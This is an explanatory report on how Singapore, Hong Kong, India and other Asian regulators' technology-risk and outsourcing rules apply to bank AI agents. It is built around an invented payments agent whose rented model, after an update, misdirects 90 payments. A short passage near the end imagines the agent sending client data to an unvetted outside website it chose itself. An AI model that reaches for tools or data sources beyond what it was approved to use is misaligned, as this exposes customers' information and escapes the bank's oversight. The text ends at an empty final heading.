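# How Asia's technology risk rules for banks apply to autonomous AI agents

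## AI agents in banks and the technology rules banks follow

Technology risk rules are a financial supervisor's requirements for how banks run, secure, change and buy their IT. Every major banking centre in Asia has them. They include who may log in to a payment system, how a bank tests a software update, what it must require of outside suppliers, and how soon it must tell the supervisor when something breaks. Most of these rules were designed for conventional software, which does the same thing each time it receives the same input, and for suppliers whose products change when the bank agrees to a new version.

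Banks in Asia are starting to use AI agents, which can carry out a task such as paying a bill with little human involvement. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, and it often relies on another company's AI model. Supervisors have nonetheless kept their existing rules, so a bank that wants to use an agent has to work out what those rules require and where they fall short.

In 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, encouraged AI in finance while moving to tighten its technology rules. On 18 November its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, presented initiatives to support Singapore's National AI Missions for financial services, according to MAS (2026). Five months earlier MAS had proposed amending 11 of its binding notices on technology risk.

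### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps and take actions through other software, with limited human involvement. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, and it does the reading and planning. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, an online companion to a research paper on governing agents in finance, lists the other parts as system prompts (standing instructions to the model), a tool layer (the connections through which the agent operates other software), memory, guardrails, and an orchestration layer that coordinates them.

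Suppose a corporate client sends its bank a supplier's invoice to pay. A chatbot can read the invoice and answer questions about it, such as how much is due, but a member of staff still has to key in the payment. A fixed automation script can make the payment by copying the account number from the place on the page that its programmer specified. If the supplier changes the layout, the script will stop or copy the wrong field every time until someone rewrites it. An agent uses a model to find the account number wherever it appears, then looks up the client's records, fills in the payment and sends it.

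Banks want that flexibility, but it makes errors harder to notice. A script often fails visibly on an unfamiliar page, while a language model nearly always returns something that looks like an account number, even when it is wrong.

On 3 July 2026, MAS published a white paper with leading financial institutions and technology companies, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which proposes checks on an agent's action before it goes through. Fintech News Singapore reported that the framework covers agents that can act on their own, not systems that only produce recommendations for a person to review. The actions covered include initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications. The law firm Rajah & Tann explains in *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* that the checks happen in real time because agents increasingly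 work too fast for people to intervene in practice.

Everyday use in mid-2026 was more modest. Agents in wealth management and client engagement often reviewed documents and generated structured assessments and personalised insights about customers, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). A banker normally decides what to do with that work. An agent that pays invoices without human review goes much further, but it is the kind of agent MAS and the banks wrote the white paper for.

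*Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* sorts agents by how much they do alone, from "assistive" through "bounded workflow" and "high-impact governed" to "critical autonomous", with heavier controls at each level. It also treats the agent's trajectory, the sequence of intermediate steps, as the main thing to control. This matters for a bank because an agent can make the right payment after opening a client file it didn't need, and a check on the final output would miss that.

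### An invented payments agent

The bank, the agent and the incident described here are invented, so that each rule can meet the same set of facts.

The bank holds licences in Singapore and Hong Kong. Its corporate clients send it the invoices they want paid, and an agent makes 2,000 payments a day from them. The agent runs on a model that the bank rents from an outside company, the model provider. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, and the bank's software sends it text and receives an answer. A payment goes through five steps:

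1. A client uploads an invoice, and the agent passes its contents to the model.
2. The model returns the payee's name, the account number, the amount and the due date.
3. The agent checks that the client has enough money in its account.
4. If the amount is under S$50,000, the agent releases the payment itself. Anything larger goes into a queue for staff to approve.
5. The agent records the payment and marks the invoice as paid.

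The provider later updates the model. The new version reads almost every invoice at least as well as the old one, but it misreads one format, perhaps a layout that prints two account numbers. Over the next three days, the agent sends 90 payments to the wrong accounts. No member of staff looks at them because each is under S$50,000, and none of the five steps compares an account number with the one the client used last time.

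The agent makes about 6,000 payments in three days, so 90 errors amount to 1.5 per cent of payments, or about 30 a day. The money at stake is less than S$4.5 million. No system goes offline and nobody breaks in. Each wrong payment is a well-formed instruction from a program that had permission to send it, and the bank learns of the problem when suppliers complain that they have not been paid.

Supervisors do worry about incidents without an attacker. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from around the world agree on common standards, has reported on how its member jurisdictions manage non-malicious IT incidents that affect the delivery of banks' critical operations. People usually picture such an incident as an outage or a botched upgrade on the bank's own machines, but in the invented case there was no outage and the bank upgraded nothing.

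### Binding rules and guidelines

The consequences of breaching a rule depend on its legal force. Breaching a binding rule is itself an offence or a ground for sanction. A guideline states what the supervisor expects. Breaching it is not an offence, but the supervisor takes the breach into account when assessing the bank.

In Singapore the binding rules on technology are Notices, which MAS issues under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022. Until 10 May 2024 MAS drew its powers over technology from separate Acts for banking, insurance and other sectors. *Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 Provisions on Technology and Risk Management*, by Rajah & Tann, describes two effects of the change. The maximum penalty for breaching a Notice rose to S$1 million, under a framework that lets MAS settle a breach for a sum that reflects how serious it was. MAS also gained the power to set requirements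 for any system whose links to others could let a cyber attack spread, even if the system does not support a regulated activity.

That power matters for agents because they work by operating other software. Even if a bank thinks of an agent as an internal productivity tool, well away from its regulated business, the agent is linked to the bank's other systems from the day it starts.

The main guideline is MAS's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines*, which took effect on 18 January 2021. The Guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers whether a bank observes them when it assesses the bank's risk, as WongPartnership's *MAS Releases Revised Technology Risk Management Guidelines* notes. A bank should apply them to a degree that matches the risk and complexity of its services, and MAS considers how far the bank observes their "spirit". MAS also states that the Guidelines do not set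 the standard of care a bank owes its customers, so a client whose money went to the wrong account could not rely on them alone to show what care the bank owed.

According to Linklaters' *MAS issues updated Technology Risk Management Guidelines*, the Guidelines do not extend to a Singapore institution's overseas branches and subsidiaries unless those offices provide IT services to the Singapore entity, in which case their practices should stay in line with the Guidelines. If a Singapore-incorporated bank's Hong Kong office ran the payments agent for both cities, the Guidelines would therefore apply to how that office ran the agent.

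The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sets out most of its technology expectations in modules of its Supervisory Policy Manual. The most relevant to an AI agent are TM-G-1 on technology risk management, SA-2 on outsourcing and OR-2 on operational resilience. These modules are guidance, and breaching them is not an offence. But a bank that ignores them may be questioned on whether it still meets the minimum criteria for a Hong Kong licence, so few banks would treat them as optional. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issues binding directions. Bank Negara Malaysia (BNM) combines binding rules and guidance in one document, marking each paragraph "S" for a standard that banks must meet or "G" for guidance.

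| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal force | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | MAS Notice FSM-N05, Technology Risk Management (banks) | Binding | 10 May 2024 |
| Singapore | MAS Notice FSM-N06, Cyber Hygiene (banks) | Binding | 10 May 2024 |
| Singapore | MAS Notice 658, Management of Outsourced Relevant Services (banks) | Binding | 11 December 2024 |
| Singapore | MAS Technology Risk Management Guidelines | Guideline | 18 January 2021 |
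| Hong Kong | HKMA module TM-G-1, technology risk management | Guideline | 2003 (first version) |
| Hong Kong | HKMA module SA-2, outsourcing | Guideline | 2001 (first version) |
| Hong Kong | HKMA module OR-2, operational resilience | Guideline | 2022 (first version) |
| India | RBI Master Direction on Outsourcing of IT Services, 2023 | Binding | October 2023 |
| India | RBI Master Direction on IT Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices, 2023 | Binding | April 2024 |
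| Malaysia | BNM policy document on Risk Management in Technology | Binding standards with guidance alongside | January 2020 (first version) |
| Japan | Financial Services Agency guidelines on cybersecurity in the financial sector | Guideline | October 2024 |
| South Korea | Electronic Financial Transactions Act and the supervisory regulation under it | Binding | 2007 (Act) |
| Mainland China | Measures on IT outsourcing risk at banks and insurers | Binding | December 2021 |
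| Indonesia | Financial Services Authority regulation on IT at commercial banks | Binding | October 2022 |

The central text for Singapore's banks is FSM-N05, which RegAlert's *Operational Resilience regulation in Singapore* lists under 9 May 2024, a day before it took effect. MAS issued a separate outsourcing Notice in December 2023 and gave banks a year to prepare, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS issues notices to banks and merchant banks* (2024).

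On 10 June 2026 MAS published a consultation paper proposing amendments to FSM-N05 and ten related Notices that bind insurers, card issuers, merchant banks, payment firms, financial advisers and others. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management* lists all 11. The proposal covers seven areas: an inventory of IT assets, IT risk assessment, capacity planning, control of changes to systems, continuous monitoring, data backup and incident management. Most of these ideas would be familiar to a bank's technology staff, but GRC Report's *Singapore Moves to Close the Gaps Between Technology Governance & Operational Reality* highlights how openly MAS is turning guidance into obligation.

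The 2021 Guidelines already call for an inventory. A bank that left its payments agent off the list today would fall short of that expectation, and MAS could count this against the bank at the next inspection. Under the amended Notice, the same omission would breach a binding rule, with a maximum penalty of S$1 million.

The proposed requirements do not bind banks yet. MAS took comments until 31 July 2026 and proposes that the new requirements start 12 months after it publishes the final Notices (Rahmat Lim, *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management*, 2026). On that timetable, the 2024 text remains in force until at least August 2027.

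### Does an agent count as a "system"?

MAS attaches duties to "systems", so a bank first has to know whether its agent is one. The cyber hygiene Notice for banks, MAS (2024), defines a system as "any hardware or software that is used by the relevant entity", where the relevant entity is the bank. An agent is software that the bank uses, so it is a system regardless of who wrote it, who owns it or what technique it relies on.

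A bank would find it difficult to argue that a rented model is not a "system" under the Notice because the bank only buys a service and never touches the software behind it. The Notice makes an exception for systems that a bank cannot control, which would be unnecessary if "system" meant only the things a bank owns or runs.

A bank is exempt from a requirement only to the extent that it has no direct control over the system, cannot make the system's provider comply, and could not reasonably have bought the system from another provider who would have accepted the requirement. The payments bank has no direct control over the model, and whether it can make the provider comply depends on the contract it signed. If the contract gives it no such right, the bank still has to explain why it could not reasonably have used another provider. A large bank would struggle to convince its supervisor of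 this, because several companies sell models that can read an invoice. Even if it succeeded, the exemption would cover only that requirement and only the model. The bank's own software around the model, which holds the S$50,000 limit and the connection to the payment system, would remain fully subject to the Notice.

The cyber hygiene Notice does not exempt AI software, and its definition is broad enough that MAS does not need to mention AI specifically. The 2021 Guidelines also apply to AI because they refer to technology and information assets in general terms. MAS has separate AI risk management guidelines, which cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). It plans to consult in 2027 on additions for agents, as Tan (2026) reported in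 *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The HKMA also has a paper on agentic AI. These texts supplement the technology rules and do not replace them.

Because the agent counts as a "system", the bank must have written security standards for it, protect its administrative accounts and fix its vulnerabilities within a time that matches the risk. MAS defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit. A fraudster would be exploiting one by sending in invoices with a layout they had learned the model misreads. In the invented case, the model gets some invoices wrong with no fraudster involved, and the Notice on cyber hygiene does little to address such errors.

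The June 2026 proposal mentions AI only as a source of risk. When assessing its IT risks, a bank would have to consider threats and vulnerabilities, including those associated with "IT supply chains and the use of artificial intelligence". In its response, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with more than 150 members in Asia's securities and financial markets, asked MAS whether the phrase meant AI risks inside the supply chain or two separate subjects. It also asked MAS to distinguish between outsiders attacking a bank with AI and risks from the bank's own use of AI.

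The answer makes little difference for the payments agent. Its rented model is both part of the bank's supply chain and a use of AI, so the bank would have to assess it on either reading. The wording would matter more for a bank that trained its own model, because on the narrow reading only the general duty to consider threats and vulnerabilities would cover that model. That duty is broad enough to cover it, but bank risk teams tend to work from the examples a supervisor names.

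ASIFMA also asked MAS to keep its AI requirements technology-neutral and to build on existing frameworks, including SAFR, instead of prescribing controls specific to AI. There is a fair argument for this, since controls written for the agents of 2026 could become outdated quickly. The drawback is that general rules leave each bank to work out how agents differ from other technology, and some will do so only after an incident.

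### Does it count as an "IT asset"?

Supervisors want banks to keep an inventory because a bank cannot assess or monitor software it has lost track of. The 2021 MAS Guidelines call the items in this inventory "information assets", which include data, hardware and software. The term also covers assets that customers or third parties have entrusted to the bank, assets the bank rents or leases, and assets that service providers use to deliver their services to it.

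Nearly every part of the payments agent falls under that definition. The orchestration code is software. The system prompt is text that steers the software, and it is an asset whether one calls it software or data. The agent's memory is data, and so are the invoices, which clients have entrusted to the bank. The model is software that the provider uses to deliver its service.

Under the Guidelines, a bank should review its inventory periodically and update it "whenever there are changes". In the invented incident, the provider changed the model, so the bank should have updated its entry, but it could do so only if the provider told it about the change or it had some way of noticing. Software companies usually give a new release a new version number, but a model provider may improve a model and keep selling it under the same name. The bank's inventory would then list the right product and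 supplier but describe a model that was no longer running.

The proposed Notice would make the inventory compulsory and require it to cover hardware, software, cryptographic assets (such as encryption keys), and open-source and third-party components. MAS did not list AI models as a separate category, but a rented model would be covered as a third-party component. The inventory may still lack important details about the model, such as which version is in use, when it last changed and which agents depend on it, because these are not the facts a bank would record about a server.

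ASIFMA's members support the aim of the inventory but dispute much of the detail. Several think the list of information MAS wants is too prescriptive for a binding Notice and belongs in Guidelines. They ask what "up-to-date" means and whether each bank could set its own refresh cycle. They point out that vendor-managed assets are hard to list, and propose that banks focus on the material ones. They also warn of overlap with MAS's AI guidelines and with a register of third-party arrangements that MAS has proposed elsewhere.

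Some of this resistance is ordinary for firms facing a large data-gathering job, but some of it is justified. A bank could reasonably keep models in a separate inventory from servers. MAS proposed that each asset's entry record how critical the system it supports is. ASIFMA would prefer banks to maintain links between assets and the systems or services that depend on them, which would suit agents better. When a model changes, the bank could use those links to find which agents to check, whereas a criticality rating would show only that something important may be affected.

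The request for flexibility over refresh cycles is harder to accept for models that banks rent from a provider. A yearly or even monthly review would not have caught an update that caused its damage in three days. A bank allowed to set its own cycle would need to treat a rented model as a special case and update the model's entry whenever the provider changes the model, as already expected under the Guidelines.

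### Is it a "critical system", and what follows if it is?

Some duties apply only to critical systems. MAS defines a critical system as one whose failure would significantly disrupt the bank's operations or materially affect its service to customers. Its examples are systems that process time-critical transactions and systems that provide essential services to customers. The 2013 technology risk Notices used the same definition, according to the lawyers Chia Ling Koh and Angelique Chan in Financier Worldwide's *Systems check* (2014), and so does the 2024 cyber hygiene Notice.

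Koh and Chan gave ATMs, online banking and systems that support payment, clearing or settlement as typical cases. They considered the threshold low and expected more systems to cross it as customers came to expect real-time service. By their reasoning, an agent that makes 2,000 corporate payments a day would probably cross it.

The bank could answer that the critical system is the payment engine behind the agent, because the agent only prepares instructions and staff could type them in if it stopped. That argument depends on having enough staff. If one clerk needs three minutes for an invoice, 2,000 invoices take 100 hours, which is a full day's work for 12 or 13 people. A bank that bought the agent to replace those people can't argue that losing it would be only a nuisance. The same agent could therefore fall outside the definition of a critical system in its first month, while the old team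 is still in place, and inside it a year later, after the team has gone, with no change to the software.

Koh and Chan noted that even if a bank has decided it can live without a system for 24 hours, the system is not taken out of the definition, which depends only on the disruption a failure would cause. Once a system meets the definition, the time limits in the Notice apply, whatever the bank's own analysis concluded.

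The label changes the bank's duties. The duties in force come from the current technology risk Notices, as the security company Tripwire and Rahmat Lim summarise them, and from the cyber hygiene Notice.

| Duty | Which systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written security standards, patching, protection of administrative accounts | Every system | In force |
| Multi-factor authentication on administrative accounts | Critical systems | In force |
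| All reasonable effort to keep the system highly available | Critical systems | In force |
| No more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in 12 months | Critical systems | In force |
| Recovery within four hours of a failure | Critical systems | In force |
| Entry in the IT asset inventory | Every IT asset | Proposed |
| Enough capacity for growth and surges in traffic | Critical systems and the systems they depend on | Proposed |
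| Continuous monitoring, with thresholds that trigger alerts | Critical systems | Proposed |

MAS also proposes to require testing of every change to a critical system and to count partial or intermittent disruption towards the four hours.

Almost all of the duties in force concern whether a critical system is running. They suit an ATM network, which does its job as long as it is up, but they don't address what went wrong with the payments agent. The agent had no downtime over the three days and needed no recovery. A bank could have classified it as critical from the start, met the availability requirements, and still sent 90 payments to the wrong accounts.

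Part of the difficulty is that the cyber hygiene Notice uses the word "failure" to define a critical system but does not define "failure". The word most naturally means that the system stops. It could also mean that the system runs but produces wrong results, and a client whose supplier went unpaid would certainly say that its bank's system had failed. On the wider reading, an agent is easier to classify as critical, since its errors can affect customers as badly as an outage. But the bank would then take on duties about uptime because its agent might make wrong payments.

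The proposed duty of continuous monitoring comes closer. A bank would have to watch each critical system for issues that affect its performance or security, with indicators and thresholds that trigger an alert. MAS leaves the choice of indicators to the bank, and whether monitoring would have caught the incident depends on that choice. Response time and error messages would have looked normal throughout. The share of payments going to accounts that a client had never paid before would probably have jumped on the first day, when about 30 payments were misdirected. "Performance" can cover either kind of measure, and a bank's IT department would by habit choose the measures it already has.

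The proposal would also have banks keep a register of their material IT risks, each with an accountable owner, measures to reduce it and indicators to track it. This would apply whether or not the systems involved are classed as critical. For example, a bank that listed "the provider's update changes how the agent reads invoices" as a material risk would need to name someone responsible for it and choose indicators to detect it. ASIFMA wants banks to decide which risks are material and which indicators to use, and argues that the United Kingdom's and Australia's supervisors and the Basel Committee prescribe no specific metrics. Some of its members also want the minimum requirement to cover only critical systems. If MAS agreed, a bank with enough clerks in reserve to do the agent's work could leave the agent off the register.

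In Hong Kong, the HKMA starts with the business service. Under OR-2, a bank identifies its critical operations, decides how much disruption to each it can tolerate, and maps the people, processes, technology and outside suppliers each one relies on. A bank with this much of the business would naturally list paying corporate clients' bills as a critical operation, and the map would then include the agent and its model provider. The bank would not have to decide whether the agent itself is critical, but it would still have to decide whether an operation that runs on time and pays the wrong people counts as disrupted.

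## Outsourcing and third-party rules

The payments bank's trouble began when someone else updated a model that the bank rents. Supervisors have had rules for this kind of dependence for more than 20 years. They call it outsourcing when an outside company does work the bank could do itself. They expect the bank to manage that work as if the bank were still doing it itself, as Conventus Law (2016) reported of MAS.

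Singapore's outsourcing rules for banks are Notice 658 and the accompanying Guidelines on Outsourcing. The Notice was issued under section 47A of the Banking Act, so breaching it carries a lower maximum penalty than breaching the technology Notices. The fine is up to S$250,000, plus a continuing penalty, according to Conventus Law (2020). Hong Kong's counterpart is the HKMA's module SA-2, and India's is the RBI's 2023 Direction on IT outsourcing.

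### Choosing a supplier and signing the contract

A bank first works out whether a service is material and ongoing, because Notice 658 applies its full set of duties only to services that are both. Clifford Chance explains "ongoing" as lasting more than 12 months. According to Kong, Lim and colleagues, writing for the law firm Reed Smith, a service is material if the supplier's failure to provide it properly may do serious harm to the bank's business, customers, finances or reputation, or to its ability to manage risk and obey the law. A model that reads 2,000 invoices a day would easily meet that test. Smaller services and one-off jobs carry lighter duties, mostly about confidentiality, if the bank discloses customer information to the supplier.

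The RBI's Direction covers IT outsourcing only if it is material, meaning that a disruption could significantly affect the bank's operations or that lost or stolen customer information could materially affect its customers. In Hong Kong, SA-2 asks a bank to discuss its plans with the HKMA before it outsources a banking-related activity. MAS dropped a similar requirement in 2016 because outsourcing had become too common and too complex for advance notice, according to Conventus Law (2016). The HKMA would therefore hear about the payments agent before launch, while MAS would probably first learn of it from a register.

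Next the bank checks the supplier. Google Cloud's *The Monetary Authority of Singapore*, which sets the text of Notice 658 beside the company's own contract terms, quotes the minimum list: the supplier's risk management framework, its reputation and track record in similar services, and its financial strength. If the supplier works outside Singapore and receives customer information, the bank must also check whether it can still meet its own confidentiality duties, how the supplier protects such information, and how the supplier binds its employees to secrecy.

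A large model provider would do well on most of this list. Track record is the difficult item, because a company that sells one general model may have years of experience with text and none with reading invoices for payment. The list is only a minimum, so a bank can add an accuracy test on its own invoices, but the list doesn't require one.

The bank then needs a written agreement. Under Notice 658, the agreement must give MAS the right to audit the supplier and let the bank demand information about the service, for itself or for MAS. It must also let the bank end the agreement in four situations, which Rahmat Lim lists: on reasonable notice, when MAS directs it to, when the supplier or a sub-contractor has failed to protect the confidentiality or integrity of customer information, or when its ability to keep that information confidential has demonstrably worsened. MAS had proposed more grounds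 but cut some after industry feedback. None of the four specifically covers a service that still runs but performs worse, although the bank could still end the agreement on reasonable notice.

The strictest rule covers sub-contracting. With some exceptions, a bank must not let a supplier sub-contract a material service if customer information goes to the sub-contractor, unless the customer has consented in writing. A model provider that runs its model on a cloud company's machines may well have a sub-contractor in this sense, and invoices contain customer information. The payments bank would then need consent from every corporate client whose invoices it sends to the model, which in practice means putting it into the terms that clients sign. The supplier must also tell the bank within a reasonable period when it engages a new sub-contractor, and the bank must then assess that sub-contractor.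 The RBI's Direction instead requires the supplier to get the bank's consent before sub-contracting. Under Malaysia's outsourcing policy, which Google Cloud also quotes, banks are to look closely at sub-contracting that makes the chain of operations more complex.

Agreements that banks signed before 11 December 2024 did not have to comply with Notice 658 until their next renewal, but agreements signed on or after that date must comply from the day of signing. Most contracts for AI agents are in the second group.

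### Supervising the service and planning to leave

The duties last as long as the service does. A Singapore bank must repeat its checks on the supplier within 24 months, and after that as often as its board decides. The RBI expects a review of the supplier's financial and operational condition at least once a year. Every material service in Singapore also needs an independent audit at least every three years, which must assess whether the supplier can keep the service going, safeguard information, manage risk and comply with the law, according to PwC's *MAS Outsourcing Notice* (2023).

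The bank keeps a register of its ongoing outsourced services, and of any others that involve disclosing customer information, and sends it to MAS twice a year. A bank incorporated in Singapore must also have a group policy that holds its branches to the Notice as though each were a bank in Singapore. This goes further than the Technology Risk Management Guidelines, which mostly apply only within Singapore. If the payments bank is incorporated in Singapore and has a branch in Hong Kong, its staff there would have to satisfy both Notice 658 and SA-2.

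Finally, the bank must have measures ready to limit the disruption if the supplier can't provide the service adequately or the bank wants to end the arrangement, and it must use them when either happens. SA-2 suggests considering whether another supplier is available, whether the bank could take the work back in an emergency, and the cost, time and people each option would require. The RBI requires an exit strategy that keeps the business running during and after the change.

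For the payments agent, taking the work back would require 12 or 13 clerks, whom the bank may no longer employ. Switching to another provider's model is much easier, since the bank's software mainly has to send its text to a different address. But a different model makes different mistakes, and a bank that switches in a hurry recreates the conditions of the original incident. Under a workable exit plan, the bank would keep a second model under contract and run it on a sample of invoices every week, so that it already knows which layouts that model gets wrong.

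### Is renting a model outsourcing?

All these duties apply only if the arrangement counts as outsourcing, and a bank could argue that it has merely bought a tool. On this argument, the model provider receives and returns text without knowing that the text is an invoice or making any decision about the payment. Similarly, a bank that buys a spreadsheet program hasn't outsourced its accounting, because its accountants still do the accounts.

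Renting an AI model is less like using a spreadsheet program than it looks, because the model runs on the provider's servers, receives the client's data and changes when the provider decides. A spreadsheet program can run on the bank's own computers without sending the figures to its maker, and it stays the same until the bank installs a new version. MAS's 2016 outsourcing guidelines listed software, platforms and infrastructure sold as a service as examples of outsourcing. MAS also took the view then that a vendor's continuing support to keep software up to date could count as outsourcing.

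Notice 658 treats a service as outsourced if the bank performed it before, or if it is integral to the bank's business. Reading invoices meets the first test because clerks used to do it. At a new bank that had never employed such clerks, it would meet the second, because the bank can't pay an invoice without reading it. The Notice's annexes list services that MAS includes, excludes, deems to be outsourcing or exempts. Conventus Law (2021) noted that the draft Notice still counted as outsourcing even some services that banks don't commonly perform themselves.

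Whether a cloud service counts as outsourcing depends on what the bank uses it for, according to Baker McKenzie's *Regulated cloud outsourcing*. The payments bank might use one contract with one model provider both to read invoices and to polish the staff newsletter. The first use is almost certainly outsourcing and the second almost certainly isn't, so a bank that classifies by contract will get one of them wrong. It has to classify by use, and notice when someone connects the newsletter's model to a client file.

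Hong Kong's definition leads to the same result more directly. SA-2 covers arrangements in which another party undertakes to provide a service that the bank previously carried out itself or a new service that the bank is about to launch.

India's rules are harder to apply. The Reserve Bank of India's Direction on IT outsourcing covers cloud computing but excludes software that a bank acquires on licence or subscription, along with the vendor's upgrades to it. An AI model that a vendor hosts and a bank uses on subscription fits both descriptions. If it counts as subscription software, even an update that causes an incident falls outside the Direction. Treating it as cloud computing seems better when the model receives customer data on someone else's servers, but a bank could find support in the text for the other reading.

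When a bank downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, no outside company is performing a service for it, so the model is close to a plain purchase. Nobody can change the model without the bank's knowledge, but the bank has to run and secure it itself.

### MAS's proposal to cover every third-party service

On 6 March 2026, MAS published draft Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management, open for comment until 20 April, that would make most of this argument irrelevant. They would cover any arrangement in which a service provider, including another company in the same group, provides services to a financial institution (Reed Smith, 2026). They would not cover work by the institution's own employees and directors.

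The few exemptions include payment systems, clearing houses and other market infrastructure, utilities such as telecoms and electricity, and services like cleaning that are unrelated to financial business and involve no confidential information. Even for those, the institution needs plans for continuity and incidents. A model provider resembles an electricity company in that there are few sellers and most customers take the standard terms. Unlike grid electricity, though, a model may change from one day to the next, as the payments bank found out.

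The new Guidelines would replace the separate outsourcing guidelines for banks and for other institutions. Notice 658 and its equivalent for merchant banks, Notice 1121, would stay in force as the baseline (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A bank would therefore still have to decide whether using a rented model counts as outsourcing, because this determines whether it faces binding duties or only expectations.

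As of early December 2026, MAS does not appear to have issued the final text. It proposed a six-month transition from the date of issue, so the Guidelines could not take effect before June 2027. Reed Smith doubts that six months would be enough, because institutions will have to renegotiate contracts with suppliers and affiliates. Until the Guidelines take effect, MAS expects institutions to re-evaluate a supplier whenever a change affects the risk that supplier poses.

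MAS argues for the wider scope because institutions now use outside companies for much more than outsourcing, and an adverse event at any of those companies could disrupt the institution or lose its customers' information, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS seeks feedback on proposed Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The payments agent example supports this, since the 90 suppliers would have gone unpaid whether the bank had outsourced the reading of invoices or bought a subscription.

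ASIFMA (2026), which also answered MAS's June proposal on technology risk, accepts that dependence on outside companies goes beyond outsourcing, but complains that the wider scope brings in many more arrangements of many more kinds. It wants MAS to set a baseline for all of them and heavier duties only for the material ones. For example, it asks MAS to confirm that non-material arrangements don't need joint continuity testing with the supplier. Some of its asset managers and other non-bank members want to keep separate guidelines, while some of its banks want one set for everybody. IMAS (2026), which represents Singapore's fund managers, supports proportionality and asks MAS to make it more concrete.

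Most of ASIFMA's effort goes into the definition of "material". In MAS's draft an arrangement is material if the institution has reasonable grounds to believe that one of three events will seriously harm it, or is likely to:

- someone misuses information that the supplier or its sub-contractor holds;
- someone gets into the supplier's books, systems or premises without authority;
- the supplier suffers a disruption, or fails to provide the service in accordance with the agreement.

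The harm may be to the financial service, to customers or the institution's soundness or reputation, to the institution's ability to manage its risks, or to its compliance with any law. ASIFMA would delete the first two events and the words "or is likely to". It would also require harm both to the service and to customers, soundness or reputation, and limit the compliance test to "key" laws. It says banks already classify too much as material under the outsourcing rules, and that the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, limited similar wording to key laws after the industry objected.

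The payments agent would be material under either version, because losing it would immediately stop payments and hurt clients. The versions would differ on an agent that summarises client files for bankers. If it stopped for a day, the bankers would read the files themselves, but if its supplier leaked the files, the damage could be severe. ASIFMA would leave the risk of a leak to the bank's cyber and data controls. This is defensible for the thousand small suppliers that hold a few names and addresses, but much less so for a model provider that sees whole files.

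Deleting "or is likely to" is harder to defend. Nobody can say in advance that a model's errors will cause serious harm, so a bank could use the stricter wording to keep almost any agent out of scope.

A third objection is that, for banks, the Notices and the new Guidelines would apply similar but not identical requirements to the same contracts. ASIFMA expects staff to spend their time sorting and reconciling them. MAS would let a bank submit one register for both, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners, but ASIFMA still fears duplicate processes and templates. ASIFMA is right that the overlap is untidy. Its suggested remedy, aligning the Notices with the Guidelines over time, would also be the cleanest way to settle the status of rented models, because the binding rules would no longer depend on the word "outsourcing".

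At global banks, the head office often signs the contract and the Singapore branch only uses the service. ASIFMA asks MAS to take the branch's limited control into account. If an agent uses a rented model, the provider's update notices might go to a procurement team in London and never reach the people in Singapore who run the agent. A branch that relies on a group contract needs at least a copy of these notices.

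### Auditing a large model provider

The right to audit is the oldest requirement in these rules, and banks have some reason to think that big technology companies will grant it. WatersTechnology's *Google Cloud Platform Bends to Regulation at SLA Level* reported that Google's cloud business, under pressure from regulators, took an industry-specific approach to its contracts with financial firms. In its guide to Notice 658, Google commits to following a bank's instructions, publishes a list of its sub-contractors and offers independent audit reports on its security. These are Google's own descriptions of its service, but they show that terms that once seemed impossible to get can become standard when enough banks need them.

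The payments bank has little bargaining power on its own, because 2,000 invoices a day make it a small customer for a company that sells models worldwide. Under certain conditions, MAS's guidelines for banks let it rely on a pooled audit, in which several banks share one auditor, or on certification by an independent party. Notice 658 also lets a third party check a supplier if the third party agrees in writing to hand over its records, though the bank remains responsible. If a provider refuses the mandatory terms altogether, Clifford Chance advises banks to be prepared to find another one.

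Audits of this kind check whether the supplier secures its premises, backs up its data and controls its staff. The provider in the invented case could have passed every check and still released the update. Even an auditor with full access to the model couldn't inspect it line by line to learn which invoices it would misread, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The auditor would have to send it invoices and check the answers, which any customer may do without a right of audit.

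The Association of Banks in Singapore's implementation guide for cloud services (2024) offers a better starting point. Its guiding principle is that controls must be at least as strong as if the bank had done the work in-house. A bank that replaced its whole invoice team overnight would check the new staff's work for the first few days, so it should do the same with a new model.

### Tools the agent picks while running

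The hypothetical agent uses a fixed set of connections, but many agents can search a directory of tools or query a data source that nobody chose in advance. Suppose the bank let its agent look up an unfamiliar payee in whichever online company register seemed most useful. The agent might then send a client's name and a supplier's account number to a small website in another country and get an answer in under a second.

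The rules are written for purchases in which someone at the bank decides to buy a service, checks the seller, signs an agreement and enters it in the register. An agent can obtain something from an outside company before any of these steps happen. The bank cannot safely assume that a brief exchange is exempt. Conventus Law observed in 2020 that section 47A is worded widely enough to cover temporary and one-off engagements, and services with no close link to banking. Notice 658 is narrower, but it covers one-off outsourced services if the bank discloses customer information, and it requires due diligence and an agreement before the service begins.

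It is unclear whether a single lookup counts as an outsourced service. The proposed Guidelines would mostly remove this doubt because they don't require outsourcing, though a bank could still ask whether using a free public website is an "arrangement".

The practical solution is for the bank to let the agent use only tools and data sources on an approved list, and to do due diligence when it adds each one. This makes the agent somewhat less useful, but that is acceptable for a payments agent.

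The same difficulty arises when a bank buys invoice software from a vendor whose product sends the text to a model the bank has never heard of. CMS's *MAS Consultations on Third Party Risk Management* (2026) reports that MAS would not forbid a supplier from passing a service through to another company, but would expect the bank to understand and reduce the risk. For material sub-contractors, it would ask for "best-effort" oversight in proportion to the risk. A vendor that changed the model underneath its product could cause the same 90 wrong payments, and the bank would be one step further from the notice.

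### Many banks, few providers

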